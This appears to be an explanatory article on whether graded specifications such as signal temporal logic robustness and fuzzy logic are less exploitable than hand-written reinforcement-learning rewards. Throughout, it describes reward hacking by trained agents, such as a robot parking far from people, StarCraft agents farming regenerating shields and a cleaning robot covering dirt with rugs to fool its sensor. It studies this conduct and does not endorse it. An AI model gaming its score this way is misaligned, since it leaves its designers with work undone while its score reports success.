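# Whether graded specifications are less exploitable than hand-written rewards

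## What are graded specifications and hand-written rewards?

A graded specification states a task in a formal language whose rules give every behaviour a degree of satisfaction, whereas an ordinary specification only separates correct behaviour from incorrect. A hand-written reward is a numerical score that a designer composes directly, usually as a weighted sum of measured quantities, with weights found by trial and error. Engineers use both to train machines that learn by practice. With either, the machine can raise its score without doing the job, and researchers disagree about whether graded specifications are less prone to this failure.

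### Rewards, policies and proxies

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent improves its behaviour through repeated attempts. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less, and the value of a policy is its average return. Training searches for a policy with a high value, using the reward as its only description of the task.

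That account is rarely complete. The intended goal is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy is the measurable score that training optimises instead. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to cover arrival time, passengers' comfort, traffic law and other factors, many of them hard to measure, and weigh them all against one another. Hand-written rewards and graded specifications are both proxies.

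### The delivery robot and a reward written by hand

A robot might carry goods through a building. It must end its run within 0.2 m of a certain shelf and always stay more than 1 m from people. The designer would also like it to move at a gentle speed. These conditions are narrower than the intended goal, which is to deliver the goods without hurting or frightening anyone on the way.

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, wrote two rewards by hand for a similar task, in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a goal and avoid two obstacles. One paid 5 points when the tip of the arm was within 0.2 of the goal, took away 2 when it was inside an obstacle's radius, and paid nothing elsewhere. The other changed smoothly with position: it subtracted the distance to the goal, times one constant, and added the distances to the obstacles, times another.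 For the delivery robot, the smooth version becomes

reward = −a × (distance to shelf) + b × (distance to nearest person),

and the designer has to choose a and b. The task itself does not supply them.

Designers mostly find such weights by trying them out. In a user study for *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 practitioners tuned the reward for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. They adjusted the weights to match an expert's preferences, rewatched video clips of flights, and repeated the process until they were satisfied. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), on simulated arm movements, describes the prevailing practice as unstructured trial and error, though a fairly wide range of weights worked in its experiments. More orderly methods exist. In *A Framework for Designing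 Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) derive the measured terms from a list of the task's objectives and fit the weights to people's stated preferences, but the result is still a weighted sum.

### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means raising the proxy in a way that does not serve, or that harms, the intended goal. Suppose the delivery robot receives its reward at every moment of a long run, so its resting place decides most of the total, and the designer has set a = 1 and b = 2. Policy A delivers the goods and rests 0.1 m from the shelf, with the nearest person 2 m away. It earns −0.1 + 4 = 3.9 per moment. Policy B parks in an empty corner 5 m from the shelf and 7 m from the nearest person, and earns −5 + 14 = 9 per moment. The proxy ranks B above A, even though A better serves the intended goal.

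Lowering b to 0.1 restores the right order, since A now earns 0.1 and B earns −4.3. But the robot also loses less reward for getting close to people. Passing someone at 0.3 m instead of 1.3 m now lowers its reward by 0.1 at that moment, so a short cut that brings it 0.2 m nearer to the shelf at the same moment more than makes up for the loss.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this kind of reversal into a definition. Write J(π) for the value of a policy π. A proxy is hackable with respect to the intended goal if, among the policies under consideration, there are two, π and π′, such that

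J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_goal(π) > J_goal(π′).

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone at 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen at 0, while the owner would rate them 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen is not hackable, because it never ranks two choices of rooms in the opposite order from the owner. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is not obvious beforehand when.

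The definition is very strict because it counts any reversal, whether or not training would ever come across it. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all policies are compared, including those that choose actions at random, a reversal always exists unless one of the rewards is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. This holds for any reward defined on states and actions, wherever it came from. A score for a whole run takes that form once the state includes a record of the run so far, so a graded specification has no general immunity. The remaining dispute is over how easily an optimiser finds policies like B and how much damage they do.

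Laidlaw and colleagues consider the strict definition too restrictive for practice, so they compare against a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving under which the proxy and the goal are correlated. They count it as hacking when optimising the proxy produces a policy that serves the goal worse than the base policy did. For the delivery robot, the base policy might be to follow the corridors at walking pace, and a trained robot that parks in the corner serves the goal worse than that.

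### Temporal logic: degrees as margins

One family of graded specifications comes from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Its formulas combine predicates, which are basic conditions such as "distance to the shelf is below 0.2 m", using words such as "and", "not", "always" and "eventually". Computer scientists first used these formulas to check programs, where the answer was either true or false.

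A true-or-false result doesn't show how narrowly a signal satisfies a requirement. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, drew two signals that both satisfy "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units". One satisfies it comfortably, and the other so narrowly that a little noise breaks it. They proposed measuring how large a disturbance a signal can bear before the truth value changes. This idea led to robustness, a real number whose sign indicates whether a behaviour satisfies a formula and whose size indicates by what margin. In general, the calculated figure is a safe underestimate of the disturbance the signal can bear.

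Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, set out the calculation for signal temporal logic, a version of the language for measured quantities that vary over time. For the predicate x < c the robustness is c − x, the threshold minus the value. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) also states the mirror-image rule for "at least" conditions, value minus threshold. The remaining rules build the robustness of a formula, written ρ, out of the robustness of its parts:

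| Expression | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x < c | c − x |
| x > c | x − c |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| always φ | the smallest ρ(φ) over all moments |
| eventually φ | the largest ρ(φ) over all moments |

"Always" works like a long "and" with one clause for every moment, so its score is the lowest score at any moment, while "eventually" works like a long "or", so its score is the highest.

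Two theorems in Donzé and colleagues relate a behaviour's robustness to whether it satisfies the formula. The first is that a behaviour with positive robustness satisfies the formula and one with negative robustness violates it. If the robustness is exactly zero, the behaviour may do either. The second is that if a behaviour satisfies the formula with robustness r, every other behaviour whose measured signals differ from it by less than r at every moment also satisfies the formula.

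The delivery robot's two firm conditions make the formula

(eventually always: distance to shelf < 0.2) and (always: distance to nearest person > 1).

Li and colleagues gave their robot arm a formula of the same shape. "Eventually always" means that from some moment onwards the condition holds until the end. In a run of finite length its robustness is just the margin at the last moment: the rule looks for the best closing stretch of the run and scores each stretch by its worst moment, and no stretch can beat the one that contains only the final moment. Take a run with five measurements, in metres:

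| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to shelf | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Distance to nearest person | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Margin to people | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The shelf clause has robustness 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. The clause about people has robustness 0.4, its margin at the third moment. "And" takes the smaller value, so the run has robustness 0.15, which means the robot satisfied the formula with 15 cm to spare. If someone had been 0.7 m away at the third moment, the margin there would have been −0.3, and the whole run would have had robustness −0.3 however well the robot parked.

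The designer chooses the thresholds and the quantities to measure, though not any weights for this calculation. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) stresses that the choice of measured signal is part of the formula, and that a different choice gives a different robustness. If a designer measures the distance to people from the robot's centre instead of its edge, that is a different specification.

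To train an agent, the designer uses the robustness as its reward. Li and colleagues gave this reward once, at the end of each run, because their formula can't be evaluated until the run is complete. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) instead rewards the agent for the change in robustness from one moment to the next. It also adds a penalty for each moment of unsafe behaviour, because after one bad violation the worst moment is already fixed and later conduct would otherwise not affect the score. The size of that penalty depends on a coefficient the designer sets, so even a reward built on a formula can contain a hand-tuned number.

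### Fuzzy logic: degrees of a vague word

Fuzzy logic, the other family of graded specifications, deals with terms like "gentle speed" that have no natural threshold. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) introduced the membership function, a curve that gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a vague word applies to a measured value. For "much greater than 1", for example, Zadeh gave 10 a degree of 0.2 and 100 a degree of 0.95. He called such a curve "precise, albeit subjective". The arithmetic is exact, but a person chooses the curve's shape by judging what the word means.

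For the delivery robot, let "gentle speed" have degree 1 at speeds up to 0.5 m/s, with the degree falling linearly to 0 at 1.5 m/s. Between those two speeds, the degree is 1.5 minus the speed in m/s, so 0.8 m/s is gentle to degree 0.7.

Fuzzy logic has more than one way to compute "and". Zadeh's main rule takes the minimum of the two degrees, as robustness does with margins, and he also described the product. If the robot moves at 0.8 m/s at one moment and 0.6 m/s at the next, the degrees are 0.7 and 0.9. The statement "gentle at both moments" then has degree 0.7 under the minimum and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 under the product. The product is never larger than the minimum, and the two are equal when every degree is 0 or 1. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) lists several other rules that share a few basic properties, such as leaving a statement's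 degree unchanged when it is joined to a statement of degree 1. The designer has to choose which rule to use.

The families overlap. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) turn formulas into rewards, using a temporal logic whose values lie between 0 and 1. "Always gentle speed" is a formula in that logic, and its value is the degree of gentleness at the least gentle moment.

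The sharpest difference between fuzzy degrees and robustness is that a fuzzy degree cannot exceed 1, whereas a robustness margin may have no upper limit. The robot gains nothing on "gentle speed" by slowing from 0.5 m/s to 0.1 m/s, because the degree is already 1. Taken alone, the clause about people has a margin of 2 if the robot never comes nearer than 3 m to anyone and 29 if it never comes nearer than 30 m, though the extra distance hardly benefits anyone. In the full formula, the shelf clause's margin cannot exceed 0.2, because a distance cannot fall below zero. The total cannot exceed 0.2 either, because it is the minimum of the clauses' margins. This limit comes from the task, and other formulas may have none.

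Advocates of graded specifications argue that every part of such a score has a stated meaning, so an optimiser has fewer ways to raise it by doing things unrelated to the task. Critics reply that the score follows the intended goal only in ordinary situations, and that strong optimisation both favours behaviour that benefits from errors in the score and leads to situations where the score no longer matches the goal.

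## Why might explicit semantics make a score harder to exploit than a hand-written reward?

People who write rewards by hand often specify a different task from the one they intend, so training produces an agent that is good at the wrong task. Advocates of graded specifications attribute this to the numbers in such rewards, which have no fixed meaning. A formula, by contrast, has explicit semantics, which are stated rules for what each part means and how it affects the score.

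### How hand-written rewards go wrong

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied reward writing in a very small task. An agent moves for 200 steps on a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 and stays thirsty until it drinks. The intended goal is to be free of hunger for as many steps as possible. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

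The researchers first tested whether a reward that works with one learning set-up also works with another. They let each of the four numbers take nine values and discarded combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. For each reward they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of every action in every state. They then changed either the weight on later rewards or the speed of learning, and trained again. Each time they ranked the rewards by how long the agents had been free of hunger. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. A smaller experiment with 107 rewards and four algorithms gave correlations from −0.08 to 0.25. Under one of those rewards, agents averaged 232,055 training steps without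 hunger with one algorithm and 107 with another.

Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because the reward suits one algorithm and its settings. Overfitting differs from exploitation, since an agent that fails to learn has not gamed the reward, but it weakens the usual evidence that a reward is sound. A designer who adjusts the weights until the agent behaves well has tested one combination of reward and algorithm, and a different algorithm may not produce the same good behaviour.

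Their study of 30 people bears more directly on exploitation. The participants, mostly doctoral students, had all studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the best agents earned a bonus. The researchers then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the intended goal. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed with them in opposite corners, so 53% of the participants had written a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout. Overfitting was common too. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had passed over an earlier reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

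The participants' remarks suggest why. Most of them (83%) judged how good each state was by itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both, and chose these numbers:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
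| Neither | 1.0 |

Although each number looks defensible, the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking indefinitely. The algorithm maximises the sum over the whole run, and an agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 on most steps without risking a long walk while thirsty.

The study covers a single toy task, and no group wrote formulas for comparison, so it shows a weakness of hand-written rewards but not that specifications do better. Booth and colleagues only suggest testing more structured methods, such as reward machines, in which the designer describes the task as a series of stages with rules for moving between them.

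Similar mistakes occur in larger systems. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that found unexpected solutions. In one, researchers trained a team of agents in StarCraft II, a computer war game, by rewarding damage to enemy units' health and shields. Some enemies regrow their shields, so the agents learned to let the shields recover and shoot them down again instead of destroying the units. As in the drinking example, each reward is reasonable on its own, but together they favour the wrong behaviour. Rewarding damage would be much safer if the enemies couldn't heal. Dharna and colleagues conclude from a similar case in a boat-racing game that nobody can judge a reward without also considering the environment.

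A reward can also be exploitable because its sensor measures the wrong quantity, rather than because it is a sum. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small world with four dirty squares, where a robot can either carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward counts the squares that a cheap sensor does not register as dirty. An agent trained on this proxy scored 23 out of a possible 24 by covering two patches of dirt, and delivered nothing to the bin.

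### A positive score guarantees satisfaction

Li and colleagues argued for explicit meaning in their 2016 paper on training a robot arm with a formula. They described reward hacking as a problem of expressing complex requirements accurately in a reward. They objected to hand-written rewards mainly because a policy can maximise one without meeting the designer's requirements. A run with robustness above zero, by contrast, always satisfies its formula. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) warned that bad reward functions are "prone to exploitation" and proposed formulas in signal temporal logic as an alternative.

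The practical benefit is that a run that fails the formula can't have a positive robustness score, so the designer can detect the failure from the score alone. In one of Kapoor and colleagues' tasks, a car has to climb a hill whose top is at position 0.4, and the formula is "eventually, position > 0.4". Average robustness over 30 runs was 0.047, with very little variation, so anyone who knows the formula can tell that the car reached the top. A designer couldn't interpret a hand-written return of 0.047 without studying the weights. An agent that exploits a hand-written reward also usually gets a high return, as the delivery robot did when it parked in an empty corner.

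However, the guarantee applies to single runs, whereas training maximises an average. Suppose one policy for the delivery robot satisfies the formula with a margin of 0.1 in nine runs out of ten, and in the tenth passes half a metre from someone, for a margin of −0.5. Its average is (0.9 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.04, which is higher than that of a policy that satisfies the formula in every run with a margin of 0.03. The first policy therefore scores better in training even though it breaks the rule one time in ten, and a positive average doesn't show that every run satisfied the formula.

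The guarantee also depends on where the runs come from. Kapoor and colleagues' controllers predict runs using a neural network that has learned how the robot moves, and choose actions by calculating the robustness of the predicted runs. Positive robustness guarantees only that the predicted run satisfies the formula, so an exact formula does not prevent an optimiser from benefiting from errors in the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a predictive model exploitable if some pair of policies ranks one way under the model and the opposite way in the real environment. It proves that when policies may change over time, such a pair always exists unless all policies rank the same under both or all have equal value under one of them.

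### No weights trade one requirement against another

Li and colleagues also objected that hand-written rewards are ambiguous, because the behavior they encourage depends on their coefficients. In their example, a robot puts bread into a toaster, and the comparison reward has three coefficients: one for closeness to the slot, one for distance from the toaster's body and one for opening the gripper at the right time. If the first is much larger than the others, the robot learns mainly to reach the slot and neglects the gripper and the risk of collision. Robustness is the minimum of the clauses' scores, so only the worst clause affects it, and an agent can't make up for violating one clause by doing very well on another.

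The delivery robot shows the difference. Let clearance be the distance to the nearest person, and let the hand-written reward be

reward = −(distance to shelf) + 0.5 × clearance.

To compare the two scores fairly, we can calculate each one once per run, from the robot's final distance to the shelf and its smallest clearance during the run. In one run, the robot delivers the goods, and a colleague who comes to check them stops 1.2 m from the robot. In another, the robot drives to an empty part of the building, where nobody comes near it.

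| Run | Distance (m) | Clearance (m) | Hand-written reward | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5 | smaller of 0.1 and 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Flees | 5 | 12 | −5 + 6 = 1.0 | smaller of −4.8 and 11 = −4.8 |

The hand-written reward gives fleeing a higher score because the extra clearance outweighs the failure to deliver. Robustness ranks the runs correctly because 11 m of spare clearance can't offset a distance clause that fails by 4.8 m.

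No value of b, the weight on clearance, ranks both this pair of runs and a second pair correctly. Delivering scores −0.1 + 1.2b and fleeing scores −5 + 12b, so reducing b below about 0.45 corrects the first pair. In the second pair, both runs end at the shelf. A careful robot stops 0.18 m from it and never comes closer than 1.1 m to anyone, while a careless one stops 0.02 m from it after passing someone at 0.8 m. The careful run scores −0.18 + 1.1b and the careless run −0.02 + 0.8b, so the careful run scores higher only if b is above about 0.53. Robustness ranks both pairs correctly, with 0.02 for the careful run and −0.2 for the careless one.

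This comparison is somewhat unfair to hand-written rewards, which need not be weighted sums of distances. A designer could subtract how far, in metres, the robot ends outside the 0.2 m zone and how far its clearance falls short of 1 m. Delivering and the careful run would then both score 0, while fleeing would score −4.8 and the careless run −0.2. This reward also ranks both pairs correctly, and it reaches 0 only when the robot meets both conditions, except possibly at the exact boundary. The advantage of robustness here comes from its thresholds and from not letting surplus on one condition offset failure on another. A careful designer can build both into a reward by hand, though a formal language supplies them automatically.

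A weighted sum also has a meaning. With a weight of 0.5 on clearance, 2 m of clearance is worth as much as 1 m of progress, and Shi and Knox count ease of interpretation among the advantages of rewards of this form. But the same exchange rate applies at 12 m of clearance, where nobody would accept it.

The way formulas combine values from different moments also blocks exploits that depend on repetition. In the StarCraft case, a designer might write "eventually, the enemy's health plus shields is below 1". The robustness is 1 minus the lowest total during the run, so an agent gains nothing by letting the shields regrow and shooting them down again. Li and colleagues retell a similar story about an office robot that makes a mess to earn a reward for cleaning it up. A formula that requires the office to be clean at the end gives no extra reward for the second cleaning. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's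 method of rewarding changes in robustness keeps most of this protection, because the changes over a run add up to the final value minus the starting value. Discounting and the method's separate penalty for unsafe moments complicate that sum.

Explicit semantics don't always remove hand-chosen coefficients, though. Li and colleagues had to rescale the gripper's clauses by hand because a clause measured on a larger scale could otherwise dominate the score, so the choice of units acts as a hidden weight. In Adalat and Belardinelli's system, the designer writes several formulas and gives each an explicit weight. For Cartpole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, they gave a weight of 4 to "always balanced" and 2 to "eventually always at the goal". A loss of 0.1 in the degree of balance therefore cancels a gain of 0.2 in the degree of reaching the goal. A special rule for safety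 formulas limits such trade-offs by giving the agent a fixed reward, zero or negative, for the rest of the run once it violates one. Progress towards the goal can't make up for an outright violation, but it can still make up for the pole leaning further within the limit.

### Each part can be read and repaired

Adalat and Belardinelli also say that rewards defined in temporal logic need less manual engineering and are easier to interpret and maintain. When an agent misbehaves, the designer should be able to find the clause that permits the behaviour and tighten it without changing what the other clauses mean. In a weighted sum, changing one weight alters the balance among all the terms. Whether people read formulas correctly is a separate, empirical question.

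Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019), in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, give a worked example of such a repair, again with a cart and pole. The usual reward pays 1 for each step on which the pole is within 12° of upright and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and subtracts 10 otherwise. Agents learn to let the cart drift slowly, because the episode ends before it leaves the permitted zone. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh regard this as reward hacking, since drift in a physical system can be unsafe. Their formula is

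always ((eventually: speed < 0.01) and pole angle < 2° and distance from centre < 0.5).

The specification tightens two limits and adds a clause about speed. A reader can see which fault each clause addresses, which is an advantage over a list of weights. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh concede that the hand-written reward could also use stricter limits, but they argue that the agent would then find too few rewarded states to learn quickly.

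The repaired formula still permits some drift. A cart moving at a speed of 0.005 always satisfies the speed clause, and it violates the formula only once it is 0.5 from the centre. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh plot only episode length and reward for this task, so their results don't show how much drift remained. A designer can easily work out the remaining gap from the formula, and could do so less easily from a set of tuned weights. But someone still has to work it out, and in this example the repair began only after people had noticed the drift.

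Hand-written rewards can be open to repair too. Osei subtracted 2 points whenever the cleaning robot covered dirt, and another 2 if it ended a run still carrying dirt. Training also drew on recorded runs of honest cleaning, because random exploration rarely finds the whole sequence of collecting dirt and taking it to the bin. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. Osei also proved an exact relation. Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or on board the robot, so

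gain in proxy = deliveries + penalised events.

In the repaired agent's final run, the proxy score was 3, which equals the true score of 2 plus 1 penalised event. If the designer caps the number of penalised events, the proxy can exceed the true score by no more than the cap. This guarantee applies to the intended goal itself, which robustness alone does not offer. It was possible because the world was tiny and Osei knew in advance every way to cheat the sensor.

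Other methods of repair don't require a complete list of tricks. Shi and Knox recommend adding varied measurements until the only way an agent could game them all at once is to behave roughly as intended. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that optimising its repaired rewards never leads to lower true reward than a chosen reference policy, so those rewards are not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' looser definition of reward hacking. Explicit logical semantics is therefore one of several ways to get a dependable score.

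### From the formula to the intended goal

Robustness guarantees a connection between the score and the formula, but not between the formula and the intended goal. If a designer gives the cleaning robot a formula instead of a reward, it can therefore be exploited in the same way. "Eventually always: fewer than 1 square registers as dirty" has a clear meaning, and a robot that covers all four patches with rugs satisfies it with the largest possible margin. The score is correct, but the floor is still dirty because the predicate refers to the sensor's reading rather than the dirt the owner cares about.

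A designer can sometimes write a predicate for the goal itself, but such predicates often give no degrees of satisfaction. Dharna and colleagues discuss NetHack, a dungeon game that the player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and returning it to the surface. A program can easily detect this event, but it happens so rarely that agents rewarded for it alone learn nothing. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. "Eventually, the player returns with the amulet" states the goal exactly, but it is equally false in nearly every run. To get degrees that help the agent learn, the designer has to add another measurable proxy, such as depth in the dungeon.

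### Why the theorem on reward hacking covers formulas

No way of writing a score removes this gap entirely. A theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that, when the range of policies is wide enough, it is almost unavoidable that the proxy and the goal rank some policies in opposite orders. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, an environment in which the agent can reach every state, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

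Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The value of the policy is then

J(π) = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F(s, a).

The reward R assigns a value to each action in each state, and a policy's score is the sum of these values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. Suppose one reward serves as the proxy and another represents the goal. Unless they rank all the policies under consideration identically or one gives every policy the same score, some small change in how often the actions are taken raises one score and lowers the other. If the policies under consideration include every slight variation on some policy, one of them makes that change and produces a reversal.

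The proof treats R as a list of numbers and doesn't depend on where they came from, so it also applies to numbers a designer calculated from a formula.

The condition is especially demanding when policies can choose at random. As an invented example, suppose three policies for the delivery robot have the following values, and a fourth tosses a fair coin at the start of each run to choose between a safe delivery and a collision.

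| Policy | Intended goal | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver safely | 1 | 1 |
| Stay put | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Run into someone | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between delivery and collision | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proxy ranks the first three policies correctly but scores the coin toss above staying put, while the owner much prefers a robot that stays put to one that hits somebody half the time. To avoid every reversal of this kind, a score has to get the spacing between outcomes right as well as their order. A formula's semantics sets the spacing by a rule, such as distance from a threshold, and nothing ensures that this spacing matches how much the outcomes matter to people.

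Narrowing the range of policies does not necessarily avoid this result. Skalse and colleagues showed that it still holds for policies whose proxy value is close to the maximum, and for nearly deterministic policies, as long as slight variations remain possible. For a finite list of policies, however, they proved that there is a useful proxy that never reverses the goal's ranking of two policies, even if it does not match that ranking exactly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a detail of this second result, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single straight line. Along a line, the value under any reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so two rewards that are not constant must rank the policies in either the same order or exactly opposite orders. Even the corrected result shows only that some harmless proxy exists, not that the designer's formula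 is one.

### Scores for whole runs

Robustness doesn't quite fit the theorem's assumptions, because it is not a sum of rewards for single steps. If the robot's smallest margin to people is 0.4, the score is the same whether that margin occurs once or ten times. Skalse and colleagues left such cases to later work.

One way to extend the result is to add a record of the run to the state. For the delivery robot, the record only needs to hold the lowest clearance so far, and the environment can then give the robustness as a reward on the last step. Adalat and Belardinelli's system keeps such a record in registers that store the lowest and highest degrees so far. If the margins are rounded so that the number of states stays finite, the theorem applies directly.

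The other way uses a shorter argument that Skalse and colleagues gave for policies that may depend on everything that has happened so far:

1. Suppose a proxy and a goal have no reversals and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
2. Let a mixture follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise, choosing once at the start of the run. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's value rises steadily from the lowest to the highest under both scores.
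3. Any policy π has the same proxy value as the mixture with some probability α, and the same goal value as the mixture with some probability β.
4. If α and β differ, the mixture with a probability halfway between them beats π under one score and loses to it under the other, which is a reversal. So α and β must be equal for every policy, and the two scores rank all policies alike.

This argument relies only on a policy's value being an average over runs. The score for each run can be a sum, a minimum or something else, so the argument also covers robustness, provided that the intended goal is also an average over runs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives the original theorem from a more general result, which requires the value to be a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. Average robustness also has this property for runs of fixed length, which suggests that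 the conclusion extends to policies without memory too.

The robot's formula can rank two outcomes wrongly when the hand-written reward ranks them correctly. Suppose the robot reaches the shelf but hits someone on the way, so its final distance is 0.1 and its smallest clearance is 0. Its robustness is the smaller of 0.1 and −1, which is −1. The robot that fled scored −4.8, so robustness ranks a collision well above a harmless failure to deliver. The hand-written reward with weight 0.5, which did badly on the earlier comparison, scores the collision −0.1 and fleeing 1.0.

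The theorem does not rule out the weaker claim that explicit semantics makes a score harder to exploit in practice. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to produce hacking. Some reversals involve complicated behaviour that would serve the goal well but earns a low proxy score, and training is unlikely to find it. They suggest that later work should weight reversals by how likely an optimiser is to encounter them, and ignore those that do little harm. By that standard, the collision is a less serious flaw than it looks. A robot that can deliver safely scores 0.1, which is more than it would get for either colliding or fleeing, so the reversal affects its behaviour only if training goes wrong or the building is too crowded for a safe delivery. The weighted sum's preference for fleeing is worse, because it holds even when a safe delivery is possible.

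## What happens when the score is only correlated with the goal?

Critics of graded specifications start from the statistical point that when a score is a good but imperfect indicator of the intended goal, many of the highest-scoring behaviours are overrated. This is one form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

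Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can fail to serve the goal. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy also selects for the error in the proxy. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches situations where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher changes the marks on a test. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the choice of proxy. They consider the regressional kind unavoidable for any inexact measure, which includes graded specifications, but how much harm it does depends on the error.

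### How much of a high score is error

Write the proxy as M = G + error, where G is how well a behaviour serves the intended goal. Suppose that G and the error are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero, with variance a for the goal and b for the error. A behaviour with score m and goal value g must have an error of m − g, and the probability density of that combination is proportional to

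exp(−g² / 2a − (m − g)² / 2b).

For a fixed score m, this is a bell curve in g, so its average lies at its peak. The peak is where g / a = (m − g) / b, which gives

average goal value at score m = m × a / (a + b).

With a goal variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, the factor is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. A proxy value of 4 predicts a goal value of 3.2 and an error of 0.8. The error averages zero over all behaviours, but not over behaviours chosen for their high scores. Statisticians call the correction from 4 to 3.2 shrinkage.

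Under these assumptions, stricter selection still raises the expected goal value, since a score of 8 predicts a goal value of 6.4. However, the score is less informative near the top. Its correlation with the goal is 0.89 over all behaviours but only about 0.4 among those scoring above 4, because their scores are similar and errors account for much of the difference between them. Those behaviours still have an average goal value of about 3.4.

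### Why rare, large errors matter most

Large values are extremely rare in a normal distribution, so a very high score usually combines good behaviour with a moderately lucky error. In distributions with heavier tails, the probability of a large value falls more slowly. Under a power law, for example, the chance of exceeding x falls only as a power of 1/x. A single enormous error may then be the most likely explanation for an enormous score.

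*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out what happens to the goal when an optimiser keeps only behaviours that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold. In one case, the goal value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error in the score follows an exponential distribution, which is never negative. Once the threshold passes 1, raising it further cuts every behaviour's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of behaviours that pass stops changing. With an average error of 0.1, the average goal value levels off at 0.90.

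A power-law error has a worse effect. An error that exceeds some large value x tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to x. Behaviours with low goal values need larger errors to pass the threshold, so those that pass tend to overshoot it by more. This makes the proxy and the goal negatively correlated among the top scorers. As the threshold rises, the average goal value first rises, then falls, and eventually returns to 0.5, as if there had been no selection.

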